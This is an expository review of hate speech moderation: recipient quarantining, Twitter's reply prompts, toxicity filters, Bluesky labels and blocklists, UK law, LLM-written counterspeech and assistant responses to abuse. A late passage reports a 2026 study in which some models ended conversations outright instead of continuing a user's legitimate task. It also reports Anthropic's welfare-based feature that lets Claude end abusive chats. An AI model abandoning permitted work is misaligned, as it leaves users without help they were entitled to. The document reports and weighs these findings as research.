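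The first two versions also let a recipient use a false alarm to suppress a comment. Suppose a customer writes under the baker's video, "Whoever called Belgians vermin is a disgrace, but these waffles are terrible." A crude classifier quarantines the comment because it contains "vermin," and the baker refuses to publish it because she dislikes the review. Kiritchenko and colleagues say that quarantining does not invade the sender's freedom of speech, but this sender can write the comment and still not get it published. Many platforms already let people delete comments under their own posts, so the baker's power is not entirely new. Letting a politician block flagged posts on other people's pages would be a much bigger change.

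The share of alerts that are false depends heavily on who uses the system. On Twitter as a whole, hate speech is so rare that a detector with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would be wrong about nearly all the posts it flagged. But for someone in Kenworthy's position, perhaps one comment in five is hateful, and the same detector would be right about four in five of the comments it flagged. This is a good argument for the elective version, because the people with most reason to switch it on would also get the most reliable alerts.

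Even so, if the detector had the dialect bias that Sap and colleagues found in 2019, it would delay harmless posts by speakers of African American English more often than those by other people.

### The work left to the target

Tomalin told the university that with quarantining "it's always your call", but someone who receives hundreds of abusive comments would have to make that decision many times. The alert itself can also hurt. When the baker learns from it that a stranger has sent her racist abuse, she learns most of what the stranger wanted her to know.

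The proposal also relieves companies of work they are paid to do. CRASSH (2019) advertised a talk in which Ullmann and Tomalin would argue that quarantining spares companies from decisions that might look like "centralised censorship". The companies would still choose the classifier, its threshold and the categories on offer, and so determine which posts users can decide about.

Recent evidence suggests that people who face hate speech want this kind of control, but don't necessarily want to approve posts themselves. In *Take the Power Back*, Luther, Heuer and colleagues (2026) asked 40 activists in Germany who had experienced hate speech to help design a filtering tool for an app like Instagram. They used a Delphi study, a survey method in which participants answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's earlier answers before they respond again. The method is unrelated to the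 moral judgement model of the same name. In the last round, participants divided a fixed number of points among the possible features for each part of the app.

The feature closest to quarantining lets users choose whether the tool removes detected hate speech, blurs it, puts it behind a warning or moves it to a "review later" folder. The activists ranked this feature first for comments in general, comments on the user's own posts, short videos and direct messages. They ranked it second for the home feed, where they put more weight on distinguishing hate speech from replies that oppose it.

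Approving each comment before it appears under one's own post, as the baker must do for flagged comments, ranked sixth out of nine. In the previous round, 71% of participants had rated it important, compared with 95% for choosing the response. The "review later" folder may explain part of the difference, because it lets users check for mistakes when they feel up to it, if at all, without delaying a conversation.

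These results have some limits. The activists were mostly from left-wing, LGBTQ+ and environmental movements, and the researchers had told them not to worry about what was technically possible. Choosing the response was one of three features the researchers suggested at the start, while participants proposed manual approval themselves later. The activists mentioned the work of setting up filters, but mainly for parts of the app they rated less important. Luther and colleagues infer that people may accept this work where the protection matters to them, and recommend sensible default settings to reduce it.

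### Friction after quarantining

*Rethinking online friction in the information society* (Tomalin, 2023) discusses the broader idea behind the proposal. Tomalin criticises the technology industry's ambition to remove every delay, which he traces back to at least 1995, when Bill Gates popularised the phrase "friction-free capitalism". He distinguishes types of online friction, including elective and non-elective, and impeding and distracting, and concludes that a future without friction would be "profoundly disturbing". In these terms, hate speech alerts that a reader switches on are elective friction, while the multipartite version imposes friction on everyone.

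Other researchers have argued for slowing people down without asking the recipient to do anything. In *What is so special about online (as compared to offline) hate speech?*, Brown argues that the internet's distinctive feature is its instantaneousness, which can encourage people to post hatred without thinking. If he is right, a short pause for the sender might prevent some of it. The game League of Legends provides some practical support for this. Kiritchenko and colleagues report that when its makers required players to opt in before chatting with the opposing team, abusive conversations fell significantly and friendly ones increased.

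In the United States, a law requiring such pauses would have to satisfy the First Amendment. Frischmann and Benesch, in *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, propose treating friction like the rules on when and where people may march. American courts generally allow such rules if they apply regardless of what the speaker says. A short delay on every post could qualify, but a quarantine requirement would be much harder to defend because it delays posts for their content. A platform that quarantined posts voluntarily would not have this problem.

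*The case against efficiency* (2026) presents friction as a way to reduce toxic content and polarisation without censorship, and proposes several experiments that could measure its effects on users. Quarantining needs a similar experiment, in which real recipients decide what happens to real posts and researchers record how long recipients take, which posts they refuse and whether they eventually switch off the alerts.

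## Warnings for writers and filters for readers

In 2021 Twitter tested a simpler way to slow down offensive replies than quarantining them. When someone was about to send one, the app showed it to them again with a prompt to review it. The recipient had no part in the decision, and the writer could send the reply anyway.

### A second look before sending

*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) tested the prompt in a randomised experiment. Twitter employed all three researchers at the time and paid for the research.

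For six weeks from 26 February 2021, a language model scored replies in English before Twitter posted them. The first time someone wrote a reply that scored above a set threshold, the software assigned them at random to one of two groups. One group, of 109,501 people, saw a prompt up to twice a day and could then send, edit or delete the reply, while the other 109,551 people never saw the prompt.

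Users sent 69% of the prompted replies as written, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. The revisions were often no improvement. The researchers compared 100 revised replies with the originals, and if that small sample is typical, 1,000 prompts had roughly these results:

| What the user did | Replies |
|---|---|
| Sent the reply as written | 690 |
| Cancelled it | 90 |
| Made it less offensive | 80 |
| Edited it but left it equally offensive | 130 |
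| Made it more offensive | 7 |

About one prompt in six led users to remove an offensive reply or tone it down. In 18 of the 100 revisions, the user only disguised a word, as someone might by changing "vermin" to "v*rmin".

Over the six weeks, people in the prompted group sent an average of 5.8 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.2 in the other group. They sent about as many replies overall, so the prompt does not seem to have discouraged people from taking part. The difference was probably small partly because most offensive replies went out without a prompt. People in the prompted group wrote only about two replies each that met all the conditions for a prompt.

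The prompt also seems to have changed what people wrote later. Compared with the unprompted group, 4.3% fewer people went on to write a second reply that qualified for a prompt, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 20%, but its counts support 12.9%.) Prompted users also received slightly less offensive responses. But the prompt became less effective with repetition. People cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share at each later one. Frequent offenders reacted to their first prompt much as everyone else did.

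The detector produced few false positives. Before the experiment, the researchers had five people label each of 1,929 replies it selected, and most of the five judged the reply toxic in 95% of cases. Hate speech detectors do far worse on ordinary tweets, but this task was easier because the labellers were judging toxicity in general rather than hate speech. A writer who is prompted by mistake only has to tap once more.

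Katsaros and colleagues did not measure how many offensive replies the detector missed, and they used the same detector to count offensive replies in their results. If some users learned to disguise their insults well enough to avoid detection, that accounts for part of the apparent improvement.

### A filter that readers did not choose

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter for readers. In July 2022 the researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements aimed at American desktop users. The participants installed a browser extension described as able to improve their experience of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, with no mention of toxicity.

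For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks, it hid every post, comment and reply that scored above 0.3 for toxicity, but only for 391 participants chosen at random. The other 351 saw everything. The extension scored English text with Detoxify, the open classifier that other researchers later ran on Grok's replies. It typically hid a post in less than half a second, and the posts below moved up to fill the gap.

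The extension hid 6.6% of what the platforms tried to show and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. These were the main effects per user per day:

| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | 1.3 minutes less (9%) | No significant change | 0.6 minutes less (7%) |
| Advertisements | 2.3 fewer (27%) | 0.6 fewer (6%), weaker evidence | Not measured |
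| Toxicity of the user's own posts and comments | 30% lower | 25% lower | No significant change |

The extension never altered what participants wrote, so the last row suggests that toxicity is contagious, at least on Facebook and Twitter. The advertising figures include the few advertisements that the extension hid, so people did scroll past fewer advertisements overall.

Platforms have a reason not to filter, because they would lose advertising revenue. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that their business depends on getting users to view or click on as many advertisements as possible. The article gives Facebook's American price in 2022 as $6.72 per thousand advertisements shown. At that price, showing 2.3 fewer advertisements a day would cost the company about 1.5 cents per user per day, or $5.6 million a year for every million users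 like these. It could recover the money only if advertisers paid more to appear in a filtered feed.

Competition strengthens a platform's incentive not to filter. People with the filter spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other social and messaging sites, an increase of 22%, and most of the extra time went to other social media. If only one platform filtered, it would lose some of its users' time to rivals.

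People may click on toxic posts without enjoying them, so a company that measures only clicks cannot tell which posts people enjoy. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. But participants rated a hateful post as less entertaining than a similar harmless one, and there were signs that they wanted more money to read other hateful posts like it. They rated a post with swearing as more entertaining than the same post without it.

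The evidence that filtering reduces use is not conclusive. With another standard method of calculating uncertainty, the overall fall in engagement was significant only at the 10% level. The threshold of 0.3 was also low, and Detoxify tends to flag swearing, so the extension must have hidden many posts that were crude but not hateful.

### Two larger trials on Nextdoor

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours who join under their real names, found no such drawback. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two randomised trials there, each with 100,000 members. In the first, in 2022, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after a member had reported them. Many people had already read the comments by then, and views of offensive comments fell by only 12%.

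In the second trial, which began in November 2023, Nextdoor used Perspective to score posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them, and hid those scoring 0.7 or more from the newsfeed. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. Members visited as often, read as much, saw as many advertisements and wrote as much offensive content as before.

The two filters removed very different amounts of content. In the second trial's control group, about one post view in 1,700 was of an offensive post, whereas the browser extension hid about one item in fifteen. Nextdoor's members may not have noticed the difference. If so, sites lose little from filtering when abuse is rare and most when it is most common.

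Grüning and Katsaros suggest that the filter did not improve behaviour because people whose posts were hidden never learned that Nextdoor had acted. Twitter's prompt, by contrast, told people that something might be wrong with their reply. The researchers recommend hiding offensive content and informing its author.

The first trial also shows how rarely people change a setting. A control on the page let members switch from the filtered comments to all comments, but they used it under 1% of the times it appeared.

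Hiding posts without asking may even harm readers. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar extension that hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. In the analysis of 664 people, symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations among those with the filter, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect.

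People with the filter also felt lonelier. The researchers think it cut them off from arguments among people they knew or identified with. The effect on loneliness was larger for users whose feeds contained more posts from peers. The analysis includes fewer than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled, although the filter did not seem to affect who dropped out. None of the participants had asked for a filter, so the results may not apply to someone who wants one because strangers are abusing them. The researchers propose that platforms label toxic posts and let each user decide whether to view them.

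### How labels work on Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, already offers this choice, and it lets outsiders apply the labels too. As Balduf (2024) explains, anybody can set up a labelling service. If someone posts "Belgians are vermin", a label reaches readers in four steps:

1. The post enters a public stream that carries everything people publish on the network.
2. A labelling service finds the post there, or gets a report about it from a user, and publishes a label such as "anti-Belgian".
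3. A reader's app collects labels from the services that the reader subscribes to.
4. The app follows the reader's setting for that label, which may be to hide the post, cover it with a warning or show it as usual.

A Belgian reader could hide the post, while a researcher who studies such abuse could leave it visible. Someone who doesn't subscribe to the service would see the post without a label.

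Blacksky, a community with its own labelling service, has a label for anti-Black harassment that subscribers can set to "off", "warn" or "hide". Blacksky cannot delete posts from the network. It invites the community to help decide which labels it uses, and moderators who know the community may judge reclaimed slurs better than a general service would.

Bluesky's own moderators also run a labelling service, which applies by default to every user of the company's app. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, an audit by Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), lists its settings. By default, the app puts posts labelled "intolerant", for discrimination against protected groups, behind a warning and hides posts labelled "rude". Readers who don't change these settings therefore get more protection from rudeness than from hate speech.

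Users cannot opt out of all moderation. Bluesky builds its in-house moderation into its app, though people can use other apps with different moderation. The company also runs separate services to comply with national laws, and users who connect from those countries cannot adjust them. Singh and colleagues found 68 labels from the German service, 31 from the Turkish one and 16 from the Brazilian one. Nearly all were instructions to hide a post or account. *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation*, a forum discussion from 2025, points out that the hidden material stays visible to anyone whose app does not use that country's service.

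### How much Bluesky's labels catch

Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026), in *Open or Blocked Skies?*, counted 307 active labelling services in April 2025. Community services had issued 34.5 million labels by then, compared with 12.3 million from Bluesky's official ones. These figures don't show how many people benefit, because subscriptions are private and a service that issues many labels may have few subscribers.

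Few of Bluesky's own labels concern hate speech. Bluesky (2026) reports that it applied 16.49 million labels in 2025, mostly to sexual images, and that software applied 95% of them. It applied the label "intolerant" only 60,200 times, always by hand. Users wrote 1.41 billion posts that year, so roughly one post in 23,000 got the label. The moderators almost certainly missed a good deal of hate speech, although it may well be rarer on Bluesky than it was on Twitter in 2022.

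Singh and colleagues looked for harmful posts that Bluesky had missed by labelling 1,000 random posts from 2025. They judged 27 to be harmful, of which Bluesky had labelled six, all using software. The other 21 included every post in the categories that moderators handle by hand, such as intolerance, rudeness or threats. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but it is consistent with moderators mostly seeing what users report.

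When moderators did label posts, they did so late. Half of the posts marked "intolerant" had been up for at least 13 days before they were labelled, so labelling can involve the same delay that Ullmann and Tomalin criticised in removals. A reader's choice to hide hate speech has no effect until somebody labels it.

The labels were also open to dispute. Singh and colleagues judged only 67% of a sample of "intolerant" posts to be harmful. But 79% of those posts were replies, and the researchers read them without the surrounding conversations, which the moderators may have seen.

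### Disputes over labels and lists

An independent service can label people for reasons that have nothing to do with abuse. Willison describes one that labeled Bluesky users who had attended private schools. Some of those users objected, including people who had gone on scholarships. The service's creator kept the labels on scholarship students, arguing that they had the same advantages later. Willison saw opportunities for abuse, but thought the service was not hugely different from a web page listing the same facts, since only subscribers could see the labels.

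Shared blocklists have caused more serious trouble. These are public lists of accounts, and anyone who subscribes to one blocks every account on it, including any its owner adds later. Bluesky let users decide whom to block, but most subscribers left that decision to a few dozen strangers. Sokoto and colleagues found that 79 people had created the 100 most popular lists, which accounted for 66% of subscriptions.

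The strangers who compile blocklists make mistakes. Nearly a third of the accounts on blocklists had never posted anything, yet some of these were on lists meant to stop spam. Users have also complained of being added to lists in error. Many popular lists are political, with names such as "MAGA" and "Far right accounts", so subscribers may be avoiding opinions as well as abuse.

Some Bluesky users attacked others by adding them to lists with insulting names. In April 2025 Bluesky began using software to check the title and description of any list a user reported. If the software finds overt toxicity, it hides the list from everyone except its creator, who can reword it and appeal.

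Being blocked does not seem to silence people. Sokoto and colleagues found that accounts on blocklists did not become less active or popular, and some became more so. This supports the argument that personal filters protect readers without suppressing speech. It also means that everyone who has not blocked an abusive account continues to see its abuse.

In October 2025 Bluesky began an experiment that relies less on individual settings. Its software puts replies that seem toxic, off-topic or in bad faith behind an extra click, unless they come from an account the reader follows. Bluesky reports that daily complaints about antisocial behaviour fell by about 79%. This does not show that users became kinder, because people can only report what they see. The company has not published how often the software hides a harmless reply.

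### Who sets the filters

Labels and filters leave users with work to do. *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 24 active social media users about personal moderation tools. It examines the work of choosing settings and what users thought platforms and others should be responsible for.

A personal filter changes only what its user sees. If a Belgian teacher hides every post that calls Belgians vermin, the parents at her school can still read them. Changing what the parents see requires a platform-wide rule, which applies one threshold to everybody, including people who would rather see an offensive post than have a company hide it. Someone could reasonably want a strict filter for their own feed and a lenient rule for the platform, or the reverse if they worry mainly about the effect on others.

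Most people do little to filter what they see. On Bluesky, 12.6% of users had blocked at least one account, but only 2.5% subscribed to a blocklist, even though subscribing takes less effort than blocking hundreds of accounts one by one. Some may not have known that the lists existed, and others may never have encountered enough abuse to need one. The German activists whom Luther and colleagues consulted wanted detailed control, but they had all experienced hate speech.

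Somebody also has to apply the labels. *Bluesky's Labeling Services Microgrants* set aside $10,000 for independent services in $500 grants, and the company had stopped taking applications by 2025. Each grant would not pay a moderator for long. If volunteers stop labeling, their subscribers lose the protection, whatever settings they have chosen.

### A legal duty to offer the choice

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain large services to give adults tools to manage their exposure to hateful and abusive content, as well as material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* gives content filters, warnings, comment controls and blocking as examples.

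The duty applies to "Category 1" services. The regulator, Ofcom, assigns services to categories based on their number of British users and on features such as recommending or sharing posts (Littlewood and Miah, 2026, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*). Ofcom published its register on 10 July 2026, nearly three years after the Act became law.

On the same day, the regulator began consulting on how these services should comply. Ofcom's *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026) set a deadline of 2 October for responses to a draft code of practice. The draft contains eight measures on user empowerment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications opened consultation on Additional Duties Code of Practice* (2026). When the consultation closed, Ofcom had named the companies that must offer the tools but had not settled the code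 it would judge them by.

Default settings could matter more than the number of tools. A company could offer a good hate speech filter, leave it switched off and lose almost no advertising, because few users would find it. If the filter were on from the start, most people would probably leave it on, as Nextdoor's members did.

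## Machine-written replies to hate and abuse

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges hate speech instead of hiding or removing it. Few people write it. *The Role of AI in Counterspeech* (Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which only a quarter of Germans who saw hate speech online intervened. Replying takes time and can attract abuse, so researchers have begun to test whether language models could write the replies.

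### Kinds of counterspeech

Suppose somebody posts, "Belgians are vermin. They live off our taxes." A reply might take one of these forms:

| Kind | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| Empathy | "It hurts Belgians to read things like this about themselves." |
| Warning of consequences | "Your family and your boss can see this post." |
| Correction | "Most Belgians here have jobs and pay the same taxes as you." |
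| Humour | A photo of a sad waffle, captioned "What did I ever do to you?" |

Other lists are longer. The earliest one that *Echoes of Norms* (2026) describes has eight kinds, and Obermaier and colleagues include messages of support for the target, such as "Belgians are welcome here".

Simple replies may work as well as clever ones. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions and found the least hate after replies that stated a plain opinion without insults, even if they contained no facts. But people choose which discussions to join and may avoid the worst ones, so researchers have to assign replies at random to measure their effect.

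### Replies written by people

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, tested counterspeech on 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets in English. Between November 2020 and January 2021, the researchers sent 259 of them an empathetic reply, 269 a warning and 284 a humorous picture, and did not reply to the other 538. Each reply was public and came within 24 hours, and no user got more than one. One of the empathetic messages read, "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this."

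People in the empathy group were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet than people who got no reply. They also posted an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. The Immigration Policy Lab's *Empathy Helps Counter Hate Speech* puts this drop at about a third. Warnings and humour had no consistent effect.

The evidence for the drop in later tweets is weak. After a correction for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value was 0.112 for this drop and 0.053 for deletions. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the replies had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05.) The empathy group also sent about 92 fewer tweets overall, so nearly all of the reduction was in tweets that were not xenophobic. The reply may have discouraged people from tweeting for a while without changing their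 views of minorities.

Several of the same researchers ran a second experiment on 2,102 xenophobic tweets by users in the United States. Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) report in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* that 5.1% of senders who received no reply deleted their tweet, compared with 8.7% of those who received a message encouraging them to see things from the minority's side. A message that only expressed disapproval had no clear effect.

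Counterspeech also seemed to influence onlookers. Tweets that got one of the perspective messages averaged 0.9 likes, compared with 2.0 for tweets without a reply. The researchers counted deleted tweets as having no likes, but the extra deletions were too few to explain much of the gap unless those tweets were unusually popular. As in the first experiment, the effect on what senders posted later was small and uncertain.

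The senders' answers show why few people volunteer for this work. Of the 418 answers to the researchers' messages, 180 repeated the hatred or attacked the account that had replied, 13 were apologetic, and the rest were neutral.

### Generated replies on X

Insults don't upset a language model, and it can write a different reply to every post. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested whether tailored replies work better than stock messages. In June and July 2024, they found people who had posted hateful content on X and randomly assigned them to five groups. One group got no reply. Two groups got stock messages, one empathetic and the other a warning. The last two got the same two kinds of message, but written by Meta's Llama 3 for each person's post. The analysis covers 2,664 people and the two weeks after the reply.

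| Reply | Deleted the original post | Hateful posts afterwards, per person | Change in toxicity of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Stock empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Stock warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Generated empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Generated warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Only the stock warning clearly helped. People who got it wrote, on average, about one fewer hateful post than those who got no reply (p = 0.022) and 0.84 fewer than those who got the generated warning (p = 0.032). The generated empathetic reply led to more toxic posts than the stock empathetic reply, by 2.8 percentage points after adjustment for differences between users (p = 0.048). It also made people less likely to delete their post than getting no reply did (p = 0.035).

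The title's claim that generative AI "may backfire" is barely justified. Deletions fell almost as much after the stock empathetic message, so the appeal to empathy may be the cause, rather than the use of AI. The researchers compared generated and stock replies in six ways, and two p-values just under 0.05 are weak evidence. None of the changes in toxicity differed significantly from those in the group that received no reply. It is safer to conclude that tailoring the replies brought no visible benefit.

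Bär and colleagues suspect that people realised a machine had written to them and felt deceived. They did not ask the recipients, so this is a guess, although Obermaier and colleagues repeat it as a finding. The examples in the paper suggest that some recipients may also have thought the sender had missed their point. The search terms included "nazi", and one person who had written "JOE BIDEN IS A NAZI" got a solemn reply about disrespect to the millions who suffered under the real regime. That post insults a politician, but most definitions of hate speech would not cover it.

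Warnings worked in 2024 and empathy did not, the opposite of what Hangartner and colleagues had found. Bär and colleagues point out that X had reportedly become more hostile in the meantime, which may explain the difference. A platform could not safely choose a strategy based on either experiment alone.

Two other trials had more encouraging results but measured different things. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 generated replies under Polish tweets that were hostile to Ukrainian refugees. Engagement with the original tweets fell, by over 20% for those with at least ten views. This result concerns how far hatred spreads, not whether the people posting it changed their behaviour. Obermaier and colleagues also describe a study by Bilewicz and others in which the share of verbal aggression fell when a bot answered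 personal attacks in two Reddit communities with disapproval, appeals to social norms or calls for empathy.

Better-tailored replies might still help. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) compared 36 ways of generating replies to toxic comments in political communities on Reddit. Crowdworkers found the replies more persuasive when the model had seen both the preceding conversation and some of the user's earlier posts. Several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse. However, the crowdworkers had not written the toxic comments, and replies they found persuasive might anger the people who had.

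### Whether the reply should admit what it is

The accounts that Bär and colleagues used looked like ordinary people's, with unisex English names, posts about sunsets and items shared from NASA. The researchers told users about the study only after it had ended. They argue that anyone who accepts X's terms of service has agreed to receive public replies. That is true, but accepting replies does not mean agreeing to be misled about who is writing them.

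The practical argument for not disclosing that a machine wrote a reply is that people might ignore a labelled one, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some readers were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human expert had, and some were told nothing. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points out of 100, and the label made no significant difference overall, though older readers responded less well to the AI label than to the human one. In an experiment with 433 people, Lin and Zhang found that disclosing AI authorship made correct scientific information less credible, which would be a problem for replies that correct false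 claims.

Neither experiment resembles counterspeech very closely. Gallegos and colleagues chose policies on which few people held firm views, whereas someone who has just posted hate speech already has a view and is being criticised for it. A better test would post the same generated replies on a real platform and label half of them as AI-generated.

Labelling replies as machine-written would probably do most damage to empathetic ones. Obermaier and colleagues cite research in which people rated AI-generated content as less empathic than human writing. They suggest that machines should point out errors and contradictions, while people express solidarity. This also makes sense ethically, because a correction is just as true when a machine writes it, but an appeal to fellow feeling is deceptive if it works only because the reader thinks a person is upset.

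Some cases are borderline, such as when someone asks a chatbot to polish a reply and then posts it under their own name. A label seems less necessary here because a person has chosen the words and can answer for them. Many people would not use a chatbot for more than polishing. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) cites earlier research in which people hesitated to use replies written entirely by AI because they lost their own voice.

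### Persuasion on a mass scale

It is not obvious that companies or campaigners should send automatic replies to thousands of strangers, even if the replies are labelled as machine-written. One argument for sending them is that someone who posts hate has chosen to speak in public and can ignore the reply. Human volunteers also already write such replies without asking permission, and removing the post would interfere with the person more.

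Machines can personalise replies in ways that volunteers rarely do. One version of Cima and colleagues' system summarised twenty of a user's past messages, including their writing style and main interests, and used the summary to shape the reply. The researchers acknowledge that personalisation raises worries about manipulation and unequal treatment. People can dispute an argument that addresses their reasons, but it is much harder to answer a message that uses a profile of them to find whatever wording will work, particularly if they don't know that the profile exists.

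Obermaier and colleagues describe experiments by Hackenburg and others in which about a third of the most persuasive model's checkable claims were false. They also warn of "censorship by noise", in which generated messages drown out real conversations. If one operator runs a hundred accounts, readers may think many people share that operator's opinion.

Hate speech is so rare on an ordinary feed that most of the posts a detector flags are not hateful. A fully automatic reply system would publicly accuse the people who wrote them of hatred, including some counterspeakers who had quoted hate to condemn it. Bär and colleagues checked every post by hand before replying to it.

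Conversations that people enter knowingly avoid much of this. Obermaier and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and others in which participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, then discussed it at length with a chatbot. Their belief weakened, and the effect lasted for months. These participants had offered the belief for discussion and could argue back, unlike a stranger who gets a single rebuke from an account that doesn't stay to talk.

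### Abuse aimed at the assistant

People also insult the software itself. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, searched 600,000 conversations with American customers and found abuse, most of it sexual, in about 5%.

An assistant's response to abuse could matter even if the assistant itself cannot be hurt. In 2019 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, criticised assistants with female personas for answering abuse submissively or flirtatiously. According to Cercas Curry and Rieser's summary of the criticism, such answers reinforce the idea that women are subservient. On this argument, the answers harm women because users learn from the assistant what behaviour is tolerated.

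To find out which answers people consider appropriate, Cercas Curry and Rieser wrote 109 typical abusive or sexual remarks and put them to Alexa, Siri, Google Home, Cortana and a range of other chatbots. They collected 2,441 answers, and 472 crowdworkers rated them for whether they would be acceptable in a workplace. These are some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Strategy | Example | Score |
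|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | "That is not something I feel compelled to answer" | 0.48 |
| No answer | Silence | 0.45 |
| Joke | "Dirt, grime", when asked to talk dirty | 0.43 |
| Telling the user off | "It's about time you showed some interest in my feelings" | 0.42 |
| Flirtation | A coy answer about what the assistant is wearing | 0.34 |
| Retaliation | An insult in return | 0.34 |

Raters in every age group scored polite refusal highest, but Cortana used it only 17% of the time and Alexa 2%. The commercial assistants more often played along, joked or said they didn't know. The best strategy also depended on the audience and the remark. Raters aged 45 and over disliked jokes far more than younger raters did. After sexual demands, the top-rated strategy was to avoid a direct answer.

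One chatbot flirted in 44% of its answers even though its developers had removed every abusive message from its training data. When a user said they loved watching porn, it replied, "Please tell me more about that!" The same reply would be friendly after almost any other statement about a hobby, so removing abusive messages could not have taught the chatbot when to avoid it.

The raters were judging other people's conversations, so their scores measure what onlookers find acceptable, not whether a polite refusal gets abusive users to stop. Cercas Curry and Rieser say that only a test with real users could settle this.

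### What assistants did in 2026

Today's assistants face a harder version of the problem, because the abusive user often wants help with something legitimate. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, tested eight models in July 2026. A simulated user asked for help with a harmless task, such as coding or planning, and then became frustrated, insulting and finally abusive over five messages. Each model went through 48 of these conversations, half in English and half in Chinese. The table gives the share of final replies in which the model did each thing:

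| Model | Ended the exchange outright | Stepped back but left a way to resume | Did some work on a task | Objected to the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88% | 15% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 65% | 17% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 6% | 79% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0% | 29% | 92% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21% | 25% | 23% | 15% |
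| Qwen3 Max | 27% | 35% | 33% | 38% |

Gemini tended to leave the conversation without complaint, with lines such as "Understood. I will leave the conversation here." Both Claude models always told the user that help was still available, but seldom gave any in the same reply. OpenAI's two models behaved quite differently, so it is hard to predict how a company's next model will behave from the company's name alone.

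The results for GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 suggest that an assistant can object to abuse without abandoning the task. The totals imply that at least 54% of GPT-5.5's final replies and at least 67% of Grok's did both. Such replies would address UNESCO's complaint about deference while still helping a user angry about broken code.

Three other language models labelled the replies. Their labels matched those of human coders well for outright endings but less well for stepping back, so the figures for stepping back are less reliable. The models were given only the last message and reply, so they could not check whether the work was good or belonged to the original task. The study also did not include real users, who might have calmed down or behaved worse.

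### Claude's ability to end a conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to actually end a conversation in its consumer apps, so that the user can send no more messages in it. The main reason, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), was the model's possible welfare. Anthropic was considering whether abuse might be bad for the assistant, whereas UNESCO had worried about what abusing assistants teaches people.

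Claude may end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. Anthropic tells it not to do so if someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. The threshold seems high. For The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to provoke Claude into ending the chat, but it kept responding.

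Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status. Its evidence comes from pre-release tests, in which Claude Opus 4 avoided harmful tasks, tended to end harmful conversations when it could, and showed "a pattern of apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content. These observations are hard to interpret because Anthropic trains Claude on written principles to turn down such requests, so it would probably show an aversion to them whether or not it feels anything.

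The company's case does not depend on settling that question. It describes the feature as an easy precaution to take in case the model's welfare matters, and the feature does inconvenience users little, since they can immediately start a new chat or edit an earlier message and carry on from there. But this also limits the precaution, because a user who wants to keep abusing Claude can do so in a new chat until Claude ends that one too.

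## Meta's 2025 decision to remove less speech automatically

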